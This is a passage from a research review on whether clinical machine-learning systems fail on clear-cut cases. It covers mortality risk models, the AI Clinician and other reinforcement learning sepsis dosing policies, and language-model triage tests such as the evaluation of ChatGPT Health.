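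A mortality model is also built to forecast death, and it learns from patients who received treatment. Most people with low blood sugar survive if they get glucose promptly, so a low predicted risk for such a patient may be accurate but fail to alert clinicians to the danger. The study counts this prediction as an error because it labels every record with persistently critical values as a death.

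The team did not ask clinicians to judge the cases independently, which limits the study as evidence about clear cases. Nearly all clinicians would surely agree that a patient with six dangerous vital signs is in danger, but they might well disagree about whether a patient with one will die. If the cases with several abnormal signs are the clearer ones, the two neural networks did better on clearer cases and the logistic regression did much worse. The breast cancer network showed the same pattern as the two neural networks. It raised no alarm for large tumours alone, but it recognised at least 90% of cases that combined a very advanced tumour, extensive spread to the lymph nodes and the highest grade. The study therefore supports the weaker form of the worry, that models make errors any clinician would recognise. It does not show that errors are more common where clinicians agree, and it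 has no set of disputed cases for comparison.

Later work has tested whether predictions move in the right direction instead of trying to label each made-up patient. If a patient's condition worsens and nothing else changes, the predicted risk should not fall. Wu, E and Chen (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models*, propose 12 rules of this kind for intensive care, but have so far run only a pilot on 61 heart disease patients. Three models with AUROCs of 0.849 to 0.900 broke the rule for ST depression, a sign of heart trouble on an electrocardiogram, in 77% to 87% of cases. Rates that high for a standard warning sign might come from an outcome coded backwards in the data, so the pilot is better evidence that such tests can catch a fault than that the fault is common.

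*Responsiveness Verification* (2025) applied a similar test to an organ transplant scoring system. The part that estimates a patient's need broke the rule for 12% of 1,000 patients without cancer. Developers can also train a model so that its predicted risk moves in the right direction, as *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk* (2026) does for bladder cancer. This method suits tumour severity better than blood pressure, because predicted risk should rise when blood pressure is either too high or too low.

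### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known model to get the direction of a risk wrong dates from the mid-1990s. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate method, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

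The project also tried a less accurate method that produced readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death. This was true in the data. Doctors considered these patients so vulnerable that they usually sent them straight to intensive care, where effective treatment lowered their death rate below that of other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017) adds, in slides for a talk, that people with asthma also tend to seek help sooner.

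Invented numbers show how this correct pattern would have become a dangerous recommendation. Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die when they go straight to intensive care and 25% would die at home. The model learns the first figure, but the decision depends on the second:

risk the model learns = P(death | asthma, usual care) = 5%

risk the decision needs = P(death | asthma, sent home) = 25%

If the hospital sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, it sends home the asthma patients, and a quarter of them die. The test records would not reveal this danger, because the asthma patients in them had also received intensive care. Caruana (2022) points out that the same model would work well for a health insurer, which wants to know what will happen under usual care.

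The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowers risk. They could have corrected that, but they had no way of knowing what else the networks had learned, so they judged them too risky for patients and used logistic regression instead. The logistic regression model had learned the same pattern, but they could fix it by changing one weight.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues analyzed 14,199 of the patients again, using a model that draws a separate curve for each risk factor, which a doctor can inspect and redraw. The model was slightly more accurate than logistic regression (0.857 against 0.843), and the asthma pattern appeared again. It also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. Nobody had noticed the chest pain pattern in the 1990s because the rule-based method hadn't produced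 rules about chest pain.

### Why risk models fail on clear cases

The asthma rule arose because the recorded deaths already reflected the effect of treatment. This fault should produce more errors on clear cases than on disputed ones. When doctors agree that a group of patients needs intensive care, nearly all of them get it, so the records contain little evidence of what happens without it. The same gap affects software that learns treatment recommendations from past records. In the invented example, if doctors had disagreed and sent half of the asthma patients home, 15% of all the asthma patients would have died, and the model would have put their risk above the 8% cut-off and recommended admission. This applies only where treatment works well, because if patients die whatever doctors do, their deaths appear in the records.

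A shortage of extreme values in the training data should also affect clear cases more when they are clear because their values are extreme. Pias and colleagues found that most vital signs in their data were near the middle of the range, with few in the dangerous zones. The breast cancer data included 81,749 grade 3 cancers but only 3,002 of the more aggressive grade 4. In test cases made from patients who had died, the network raised alarms slightly less often for grade 4 (63.9%) than for grade 3 (65.8%). In the pneumonia model, the predicted risk appeared to drop after the age of 100, which Caruana and colleagues attributed to having very few patients that old. A shortage of extreme values gives no reason to expect errors on patients who are obviously well, who are also clear cases, because the records contain many of them.

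Pias and colleagues tried to add more seriously ill patients to the training data with two standard methods that generate extra death cases from the existing ones. The models still missed many critical conditions. The researchers argue that the existing cases cover too narrow a range for these methods to work.

Facts missing from the record can cause errors on any case, but they matter most when clinicians agree because of something they can see. A patient who looks grey and exhausted may be a clear case to staff at the bedside but a disputed one among clinicians who read only the record. If researchers define clear cases by the judgment of bedside staff, missing facts will produce many apparent failures. Most of those failures should disappear if a panel reading the same record as the software decides which cases are clear, because the panel will be unsure about those patients too.

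Patient records indirectly capture some bedside judgement. In the pneumonia data, patients without a measurement of blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, had a lower predicted risk, probably because doctors seldom order the test for people who look healthy. A model that uses such clues partly repeats the doctor's own judgement. *Performance, Recalibration, and Implementation of In-Hospital Mortality Prediction Models for Myocardial Infarction*, a review of models for heart attack patients, warns that measurements taken after a clinical decision can inflate a model's AUROC.

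Training that rewards average accuracy should increase errors on rare cases of every kind. On the MIMIC-III records, a model that predicted survival for everyone would be right 86.8% of the time and miss every death. In *Cardiac mortality prediction in patients undergoing PCI* (2025), a study of patients who had a procedure to open narrowed heart arteries, the best-calibrated model had a sensitivity near zero, meaning it missed almost every death. Adding synthetic edge cases to the training data raised another model's sensitivity, but only to 10%. Training for average accuracy should improve predictions on common clear cases, because frequent, consistent patterns are the easiest to learn.

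Developers who are rewarded for average accuracy also have little reason to correct the other faults, because a model that has learned the asthma pattern scores better on past records than one that hasn't. Giving each death more weight in training made little difference in most of Pias and colleagues' tests. They suggest checking patients against simple medical rules first, so that those with obviously dangerous values never reach the model, though they expect such rules to take a lot of work to write for data that change from hour to hour.

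## Treatment recommendations for sepsis learned from past records

When a mortality model gets a clear case wrong, it gives the doctor a misleading estimate of risk, but the doctor still has to decide what to do. A treatment recommender suggests a specific dose. In sepsis, doctors disagree about the blood pressure target (traditionally a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg) and, as *Artificial intelligence in health care* notes, about how to balance fluids against vasopressors to reach it. Researchers hope that software can help settle these debates by learning from past records. But it also gives advice on patients whose treatment doctors hardly disagree about, for whom past records are a poor guide.

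### How the AI Clinician chooses a dose

The best-known system of this kind is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*. It uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns which series of actions earns the most reward. Such software usually learns by trial and error, which would be unethical with sepsis patients, so the team used records of past treatment. They built the system on 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III, the Boston database that Pias and colleagues also used, and tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 other American hospitals.

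The team turned the records into a kind of board game:

1. They cut each patient's stay into 4-hour steps, covering up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis, and described each step by 48 variables, such as vital signs and laboratory results.
2. A clustering algorithm sorted the steps into 750 groups of similar ones. Each group is a "state" that a patient can be in.
3. They divided fluid doses into five levels (none, and four quartiles of the doses doctors had given) and did the same for vasopressors. Together these make a grid of 25 possible actions.
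4. For each state and action, they counted how often patients had moved to each of the other states. These counts give the probability of each move.
5. A patient who was alive after 90 days earned a reward of +100, and one who had died earned −100. Nothing that happened in between earned any reward.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. To find the best one, the software needs to know what each dose is worth in each state:

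value of a dose = sum over next states of [probability of moving there × (reward + 0.99 × value of being there)]

The 0.99 makes later rewards count slightly less than earlier ones. Suppose a patient given dose A has a 70% chance of moving to a state worth 60 and a 30% chance of moving to one worth −20. Dose A is then worth 0.99 × (42 − 6), or about 36. If dose B raises the chance of the better state to 90%, it is worth about 51, and the software selects it. The AI Clinician starts with a random policy, calculates these values, assigns each state the dose with the highest value, and repeats until nothing changes.

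The AI policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had given. Patients in the test hospitals received vasopressors 17% of the time, but would have received them 30% of the time under the policy.

### Scoring a policy that nobody followed

Off-policy evaluation means estimating from past records how patients would have fared under a treatment rule that nobody used on them. Komorowski and colleagues used a method called weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to treat them as the policy would have. In simplified form:

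weight of a patient = product over all steps of (probability that the policy gives the dose the patient received / probability that doctors give it)

value of the policy = sum of (weight × reward) / sum of weights

The AI policy picks a single dose for each state, so a patient who received a different dose even once would have a weight of zero. To avoid excluding nearly every patient, the team assumed that the policy gives its preferred dose 99% of the time and another dose 1% of the time. If the other 24 doses share the 1% equally, a patient with one mismatch still has only about 1/2,400 the weight of a similar patient with none, assuming doctors were as likely to give the mismatched dose as the preferred one.

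The average stay had about 14 steps. If doctors gave the AI's preferred dose half the time, independently at each step, only about one patient in 16,000 would have received it at every step, and the Boston validation set had 3,417 patients. At 80%, about 150 of the 3,417 would have. The further a policy departs from normal practice, the fewer patients its score depends on.

In the test hospitals, the median estimated value was 84.5 for the AI policy and 56.9 for the doctors' treatment. If we ignore the discount for later rewards, these values correspond to death rates of about 8% and 22%. It would be very surprising if different doses of fluid and vasopressor could prevent nearly two thirds of deaths, especially since Komorowski and colleagues note that attempts to develop new sepsis treatments had all failed over the previous 10–15 years.

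The researchers also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to those the AI recommended. This is weak evidence for the AI's recommendations, because patients who needed unusual doses may have been sicker to begin with.

### When nearly everyone gets the same treatment

To compare two treatments, researchers need overlap, meaning that enough similar patients received each one. Clear cases tend to lack it. In an invented group of 1,000 patients with very low blood pressure, doctors give 990 a vasopressor, and 60% of them survive. The other 10, who are atypical in some way, don't receive one, and 8 survive. In a second invented group, doctors are evenly split over a different decision, with the same two survival rates as in the first.

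| | Patients | Survived | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear decision: vasopressor | 990 | 594 (60%) | 1.6 points |
| Clear decision: no vasopressor | 10 | 8 (80%) | 12.6 points |
| Disputed decision: option A | 500 | 300 (60%) | 2.2 points |
| Disputed decision: option B | 500 | 400 (80%) | 1.8 points |

A naive learner picks the treatment with the higher survival rate, which is option B in the disputed decision and no vasopressor in the clear one. The 20-point difference has a standard error of 2.8 points in the disputed decision, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. In the clear decision the standard error is 12.7 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

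Even a very harmful choice can look beneficial by chance. Suppose that withholding the vasopressor lowers survival to 40%. About 5% of the time, at least 7 of the 10 untreated patients will still survive, and the learner will recommend withholding. If there are five rarely used alternatives, each as harmful and each with ten patients, the chance that at least one looks better than the standard treatment is about 25%. With 500 treated and 500 untreated patients, the learner would almost never mistake a harm this large for a benefit.

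Weighted importance sampling doesn't help if it uses the same 1,000 patients. Under a policy of withholding treatment, each untreated patient has a weight of 0.99/0.01, or 99, and each treated patient has a weight of about 0.01. The ten untreated patients therefore have 99% of the total weight, and the estimated survival rate is 79.8%, although only 60.2% of the 1,000 patients survived. Testing the policy on new patients, as Komorowski and colleagues did, should usually reveal a result that was due to chance.

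Data from new patients won't reveal the other problem, that the ten untreated patients were atypical. Their blood pressure may always be low and they felt fine, or the reading may have been wrong. Doctors would have withheld the drug for a good reason that isn't in the data, and doctors at the next hospital would do the same. With 100,000 patients, 1,000 of them untreated, the standard error for the untreated group would shrink to 1.3 points, but the conclusion would be just as wrong. When doctors disagree about treatment, the choice is more likely to depend on who is on duty, so the treated and untreated groups are more likely to be alike, though they may still differ.

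This bias can also run in the other direction. Doctors stop vasopressors when they judge further treatment futile. Software trained on those patients' records could treat stopping the drugs as a cause of death, or copy decisions that were never meant to prolong life. Komorowski and colleagues therefore excluded patients whose vasopressors were stopped by the end of the recorded period and who died within the next 24 hours.

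There is evidence that learned policies go wrong in this way. *Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) cites *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) for sepsis policies that associated intensive treatment with death, because the sickest patients received it. These policies recommended milder treatments that doctors had rarely given to such patients.

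The overlap argument is the best reason to believe the strong form of the worry about clear cases, but developers can address the problem by excluding rarely used treatments. The AI Clinician ignored only actions that doctors had taken fewer than five times in a given state, so excluding the ten patients in the example would take a stricter rule, such as ignoring any treatment given to fewer than 5% of patients. On clear cases, the software would then repeat what doctors do, which is safe as long as the doctors are right, but it could never detect a mistake they all made.

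### The zero-drug policy

For comparison, Komorowski and colleagues also scored a policy of never giving fluid or vasopressors. In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noticed that this policy scored higher than the doctors' treatment in most of the 500 versions of the model, and wrote that this "does not pass the smell test".

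The scoring method has been blamed for favoring a policy of giving no drugs over the doctors' treatment. Patients who received neither drug were mostly the healthiest ones, so their survival raises the score of a no-drug policy. Some very sick patients die despite excellent care, and those deaths lower the doctors' score. The same deaths barely affect the score of a policy that would have treated these patients differently, because the method gives them almost no weight when scoring that policy.

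The original team replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They agreed that the estimate for the zero-drug policy uses only the healthiest patients, and said it therefore cannot be compared with the other two. They denied that the AI policy benefits from the same bias. If it did, they argued, the AI would mostly recommend giving nothing, but it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give.

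This is a fair answer to the charge that the AI had learned to withhold treatment, but it does not show that the scoring method is reliable. Both sides accept that weighted importance sampling can give a high score to a policy that would kill people, and the AI policy's high score came from that method.

Jeter and colleagues also built their own version of the system, using data from 5,366 MIMIC-III patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors, and time steps of one hour instead of four. In one patient, mean arterial pressure stayed below 65 mmHg for much of a 15-hour period, and the system recommended no treatment. This looks like an error that any intensive care doctor would recognise.

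Komorowski and colleagues objected that the example was cherry-picked and came from a different model. They added that the patient's own doctors had tolerated a pressure of 50 mmHg for more than ten hours while hardly increasing the vasopressor, and suspected that something outside the data explained this. If so, the case was less clear than it looks on a chart, and a panel of doctors who had all the information might have agreed with the software. The example shows that such systems can recommend no treatment at a dangerously low pressure, but it does not show that the AI Clinician did so, or how often.

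The two teams disagreed about which cases are clear. Vasopressors act almost immediately, so a patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover within a single 4-hour step. The data for that step may then show a normal average pressure and a dose of vasopressor, and the software could learn from this to give vasopressors to patients with normal pressure. Jeter and colleagues wrote that doctors would universally regard this as harmful. Komorowski and colleagues replied that when to start vasopressors is an open question, and cited a randomised trial in which starting them earlier brought shock under control more often. But the patients in that trial were in septic shock, so it provides little evidence about people whose blood pressure is normal. Neither team asked a panel of doctors to judge the cases independently.

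They also disagreed about what the software should be rewarded for. Jeter and colleagues thought it should get some reward for restoring blood pressure, since otherwise it might never learn what vasopressors are for. The original team answered that trials had found no difference in mortality between blood pressure targets, and that treatments that improve short-term measurements sometimes reduce long-term survival.

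### Six patients against 161

Ji and colleagues took a more systematic approach. They rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code, using 20,090 MIMIC-III admissions, and looked for points where its advice or predictions seemed odd. They then used the model to simulate the patient's course from those points and compared it with the real patient's notes.

One search found 15 states in which doctors had given the AI's preferred dose at most 1% of the time. In one, patients had mostly normal measurements apart from a slightly raised white blood cell count. Doctors most often gave these patients 30 mL of fluid over four hours, barely enough to keep a drip open, and no vasopressor. The AI recommended 848 mL of fluid and a moderate dose of vasopressor.

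The patient whose notes they read was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Her doctors had already stopped or greatly reduced both treatments and were giving her drugs to remove excess fluid. Restarting the fluids would probably have increased her risk of fluid on the lungs. She went home five days after the operation.

The recommendation was based on six patients in that state whose doctors had given them the treatment, all of whom survived. Doctors had given the common treatment 161 times, and 148 patients (92%) survived. The software recommended the rarer treatment because its survival rate was higher, but if the two treatments were equally effective, there would still be a 60% chance that all six patients would survive. Six cases is also just above the AI Clinician's minimum of five.

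This is the overlap problem in a real model, except that the software recommended treating a patient who didn't need it instead of withholding treatment from one who did. Ji and colleagues found similar recommendations when they looked at the 100 states in which doctors had most rarely chosen the treatment the AI recommended. On average, doctors had chosen it 6.4 times per state, or 1.5% of the time. Their most common treatment included no vasopressor in 99 of the 100 states, but the AI recommended a vasopressor in 87 of the 100, and a large dose in 49. These states accounted for 26.2% of the transitions in the training data.

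In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues wrote that the AI Clinician does not suggest decisions that doctors almost never make. As evidence, they reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment. In the other 237 states, nearly a third, 5% or fewer had. Ji and colleagues' version was not identical to the original, but their results suggest that recommending treatments doctors rarely chose was a problem.

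It is harder to say how many of the 100 states were clear cases. On average, the most common treatment accounted for only 35.7% of the doctors' choices. With 25 actions to choose from, some of that spread must reflect small differences in fluid dose, and doctors may have agreed much more closely about whether to give a vasopressor. But Ji and colleagues don't report how often doctors agreed on that, and they searched for the worst examples. Their study therefore supports only the weaker concern, that the software makes obvious mistakes.

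The second search looked for patients whose predicted outcomes were far better than their actual ones. One had advanced lung cancer and died of respiratory failure. In all five simulations, he was alive after 90 days, although the policy could change only his fluids and vasopressors.

The model also predicted discharge for patients who were still on vasopressors, which intensive care units would not normally do. Among real patients whose records ended with discharge and survival, 4.9% were still receiving a vasopressor in the last recorded step, compared with 52.8% of simulated patients.

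### How design choices change the advice

Ji and colleagues traced some of these oddities to seemingly harmless data-processing decisions. The published code cuts off each patient's record after 20 steps, then adds an artificial final move to survival or death, depending on what eventually happened. A patient who is still critically ill at step 20 therefore appears to leave intensive care at once. The model has no information about which step it is on, so it learns that any critically ill patient has some chance of leaving within four hours.

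Average results can hide this kind of fault. In their reply to Jeter and colleagues, Komorowski and colleagues checked the model by simulating 2.5 million patients. The simulated death rate was 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in reality, and the average stay was 14.51 steps, compared with 14.42. But Ji and colleagues found that the distributions did not match. Real stays clustered around a typical length, while the simulation produced far too many very short ones.

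The comparison between the AI and doctors also depends on how researchers group patients into states. Komorowski and colleagues kept the AI policy fixed and re-estimated the doctors' policy from 500 different groupings. The AI was ahead by a clear statistical margin in 66.4% of them, but in the other third, an arbitrary choice of grouping removed that clear advantage.

Most later studies have kept the 4-hour step. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2026) note that despite concerns about this step, nobody had established how much it matters in practice. They compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours.

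A different scoring method can also reverse the strange result for untreated patients. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) compared three simple policies on 500 MIMIC-III stays: always give intravenous fluid, never give it, or give it only to patients with a score of at least 3 on SOFA, a scale of organ failure from 0 to 24. Never giving fluid did worst, as most doctors would expect. It scored 68.63, compared with 65.92 for the SOFA rule and 62.10 for always giving fluid, where lower is better. However, the study considered only fluids, and it used only stays with complete data for 20 steps, which excludes anyone who died or recovered quickly.

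Scores like these average over all patients, so even a good scoring method could miss a policy that fails on a few clear cases. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) proposes a more direct check, which changes a patient's measurements in a controlled way and tests whether the recommended doses adjust in line with the international sepsis guidelines. This resembles the tests that worsen one vital sign to see whether a risk model's predicted risk rises. The check suits clear cases because a guideline can supply the right answer even when hardly any patients in the records received the alternative treatment.

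### When to add vasopressin

The most prominent recent study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), used reinforcement learning to look for the best time to start vasopressin, a question on which doctors differ. Guidelines suggest considering vasopressin as a second vasopressor if blood pressure remains too low on norepinephrine, but no randomised trial has established when to start it. The researchers trained their model on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. In the three test datasets, the share of patients who received vasopressin ranged from 20% to 48%, so there were many patients who received it and many who did not.

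The design avoids several of the AI Clinician's problems. Each step lasts one hour, and the only choice is whether to start vasopressin, so there are no rare dose combinations to recommend. The reward combines survival with blood pressure, organ failure, norepinephrine dose and lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood during shock), much as Jeter and colleagues had wanted.

The learned rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of the test patients, whereas doctors started it in 31%. The rule would also have started it at a lower dose of norepinephrine (median 0.20 µg/kg/min, compared with 0.37). When doctors' decisions matched the rule, the odds of death in hospital were 19% lower after adjustment for recorded differences between patients (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). Three simpler rules, such as starting vasopressin when lactate exceeds 4 mmol/L, did worse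 than the doctors.

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty in the 19% figure. When the researchers used 2-hour steps, or gave every part of the reward the same weight, the result was no longer statistically significant. Giving later rewards slightly less weight changed the odds ratio to 0.91, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.11. They also calculated that an unrecorded factor could explain the whole result if it were associated with both following the rule and dying by a ratio of about 1.46. Such a factor seems plausible in intensive care, since the model did not include the source of the infection or how quickly doctors dealt with it.

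Doctors gave vasopressin to 2,362 patients for whom the rule also recommended it, but the timing matched to the hour for only 338 (14%) of them. The rule recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, while doctors gave it to 31%, so it often recommended the drug where doctors chose not to give it. Some of those patients may have been borderline cases, while others may have been recovering so well that hardly any doctor would have added a second drug. Kalimouttou and colleagues compare the rule with average practice, so their main results don't separate these two groups.

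The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review of the study, notes that earlier randomised trials found no significant reduction in deaths with vasopressin, which gives some reason for caution. But those trials didn't test this rule, and the drug could still help if doctors gave it at the right time. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care physician quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, said the study doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

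All of these sepsis results, including those of the AI Clinician's critics, are retrospective. The researchers estimated what would have happened to past patients, and no doctor received the advice while treating them. Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomised trials before anyone uses their rule at the bedside, and Komorowski and colleagues said in 2018 and 2019 that the AI Clinician needed prospective testing. Researchers have tested reinforcement learning prospectively for other conditions. *Insulin4RL* (2026), for example, cites a 2023 proof-of-concept trial in type 2 diabetes, where doctors can measure a dose's effect on blood sugar far sooner than they could measure 90-day survival.

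## Language models tested on written cases and patient records

In a widely reported test using written cases, a chatbot did worst on the most urgent and least urgent patients. Yet language models should have less trouble with clear cases than models trained on past records, which contain few clear cases where the patient received the alternative treatment. Language models learn mostly from text, and textbooks and guidelines repeat the agreed answer to a clear case many times. They are also easier to test, because researchers can write up a patient, decide in advance how clear the case is, and ask for an answer.

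### The emergencies that ChatGPT Health missed

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health chatbot for the public that, among other things, advises people how urgently they need care (triage). Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested this advice in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and the other with test results or vital signs as well. They ran each of the 60 written cases under 16 conditions, which produced 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles such as poor insurance, and whether a friend or relative had played the symptoms down or up.

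Three physicians independently set the reference standard on a four-level scale, using guidelines that one of them had collected. Their agreement was high (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.90). For half of the cases they accepted only one level, and the researchers called these "clear". For the other half, the "edge" cases, they accepted two neighbouring levels. On the clear cases, the chatbot did well only in the middle of the scale:

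| Correct advice | Written cases | Responses | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |

In 33 of the 64 emergency responses (52%), the chatbot advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, which is less urgent than the reference standard (under-triage). In 83 of the 128 non-urgent responses (65%), it advised more care than necessary, usually by one level, but it never advised going to the emergency department.

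The four emergency cases cover only two conditions. One is an asthma attack in a 36-year-old who had used a rescue inhaler four times without relief. The other is diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In one reply, the chatbot mentioned that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly raised, an early sign of failing breathing, but played this down. It missed no emergencies in a separate set of 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and a torn aorta.

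### Whether these were clear cases

In the study, 66% of responses to clear cases were correct, while 96.0% of responses to edge cases were acceptable. The scoring favours edge cases, however, so this gap may not mean that errors are more common where clinicians agree. In an edge case, either of two neighbouring levels on a four-level scale was acceptable, and any such pair includes at least one of the two middle levels. A chatbot that avoided both ends of the scale could therefore get every edge case right and every emergency wrong. ChatGPT Health did lean towards the middle. When both "within 24–48 hours" and "emergency department now" were acceptable, it chose the less urgent option 72.7% of the time.

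The physicians largely agreed that an edge case had two reasonable answers, but the labels don't show how many of them would have chosen each answer independently.

The researchers write in their article that no experienced clinician would delay care for the patients whose emergencies the chatbot missed. But in a press release from their institution, Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), Ramaswamy says that the chatbot handled textbook emergencies well and struggled where "the danger is not immediately obvious". If that description is right, many of the misses were on cases that doctors would find less clear.

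The asthma case may not have been clear-cut. A physician who later audited the test for another research team did not think the emergency department was the only defensible answer for a patient who could still speak in full sentences. The ketoacidosis case with laboratory results is better evidence of failure on a clear case, because doctors treat ketoacidosis as an emergency by definition. The chatbot under-triaged it in 5 of 16 responses, sometimes citing reassuring results, but never did so in the 16 responses to the version without results. This supports the weaker form of the worry, though it is only one case. The 52% figure would have been 17% (33 of 192) if the researchers had counted the textbook emergencies in the same group.

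Many of the errors on non-urgent patients are less serious than they look. When a patient had a sore throat and a negative strep test, the chatbot always gave the right advice. Without the test result, it told the patient to see a doctor in 13 of 16 responses, but a doctor who had not seen the patient might also have wanted a test. Across all non-urgent cases, it advised too much care in 95.3% of responses without test results and 34.4% with them.

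The chatbot was steadier on clear cases when it was given remarks from friends or relatives, such as a friend saying that the problem was nothing serious. These remarks had no significant effect on under-triage in clear cases, but with them the share of edge cases in which the chatbot's advice changed rose from 3.3% to 13.3%.

A better example of failure on a clear case is ChatGPT Health's inconsistent display of a banner linking to a suicide crisis line. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained no test results, but in none of the 16 when it included normal laboratory results, which have no bearing on the risk of suicide. Clinicians might disagree about whether that patient needs to go to an emergency department, but hardly any would object to offering a crisis line.

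Because the product is for consumers, these errors would affect trust differently than if intensive care staff saw them. A doctor who reads that ketoacidosis can wait until tomorrow can recognise the mistake and stop trusting the tool. A patient may have no reason to doubt the advice, so the greater danger is that they will rely on it.

### What changed when the answer format changed

OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect how people use the product. According to Medical Economics, a spokesperson said that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for giving a recommendation from a single prompt. OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) reported a similar reply. The objection is partly fair, because the test prompt required the chatbot to answer with one of four letters even if it would normally ask a question.

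Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, reran the base version of all 60 cases on six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They could not test ChatGPT Health itself, which was not available in Australia. They used the original prompt and three alternatives, and a physician checked that the rewritten cases kept the same facts and urgency. On the four emergency cases, the results were:

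| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation | 16.7% |
| Original | Free prose | 35.4% |
| Patient's own style | Free prose | 50.0% |
| Patient's own style | Letter only | 20.8% |

The models scored worse when they could answer freely, the opposite of what OpenAI's objection might suggest. However, much of the difference comes from how the free-text replies were graded. In the ketoacidosis case without laboratory results, a typical reply advised checking blood sugar and ketones immediately, being seen the same day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or impossible to get. Two automated graders, told to score only the main recommendation, classed such replies as "within 24–48 hours". The physician who audited a sample considered two of these replies appropriate and safe.

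About 60% of the prose replies gave advice that depended on something the patient had not yet checked or reported, and 37% asked a question. Neither format lets the patient answer. Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore call for a test with scripted patient replies, which would address OpenAI's objection.

In an earlier experiment, the researchers used their own asthma case, and the answer format had the opposite effect. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in 0% to 24% of runs when they had to choose a lettered option, but in every run when they answered in prose. Two Claude models recommended it in every run in both formats. The format can therefore create apparent failures or hide them, depending on the case and the model.

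The audit also casts doubt on some of the reference answers. For 15 replies chosen because their grading was contested, the physician's own view of the right urgency fell within the accepted range only six times. This shows that three physicians working from the same guidelines can agree closely and still disagree with a fourth. It doesn't show that the standard is wrong in general, because the examples were deliberately difficult and only one physician judged them.

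Newer models have also missed emergencies in other triage tests. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared models on respiratory questions. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of the 50 high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged 8, and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11. ChatGPT-5.5 gave an exact or acceptable answer in 84% of the high-risk cases and 91% of the others. A high-risk case isn't necessarily a clear one, but doctors are likely to notice a missed emergency.

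A model's stated confidence may be little help in finding these errors. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports 23 cases of emergency under-triage, and the chatbots expressed high confidence in all 23. They also expressed high confidence in 95.6% of all rated answers, so the ratings hardly helped to tell good advice from bad.

### Better answers where experts agree

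*Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios* (Oseledchyk, Weber and Kasenda, 2026) grouped cases by how far experts agreed, whereas triage tests group them by urgency. The study tested four language models on 81 multiple-choice questions about early breast cancer, on which 61 to 69 specialists had voted at an international conference. A model's answer counted as agreement if it matched the specialists' most popular choice.

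Some questions had more options than others, so the researchers adjusted the measure of consensus. If P is the share of experts who chose the most popular answer and k is the number of options:

consensus strength = 100 × (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

With four options, the consensus strength is 0 when the experts' votes are evenly spread, 60 when 70% of them choose the same option, and 100 when they all do.

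The models matched the panel on 54% to 64% of questions. They agreed with it more often when its consensus was stronger, the reverse of what the strong form predicts. Agreement stayed below 50% where consensus was weak and reached 75–100% where the panel was nearly unanimous. Each extra point of consensus strength multiplied the odds of agreement by 1.04, so a 50-point rise multiplied them by about seven.

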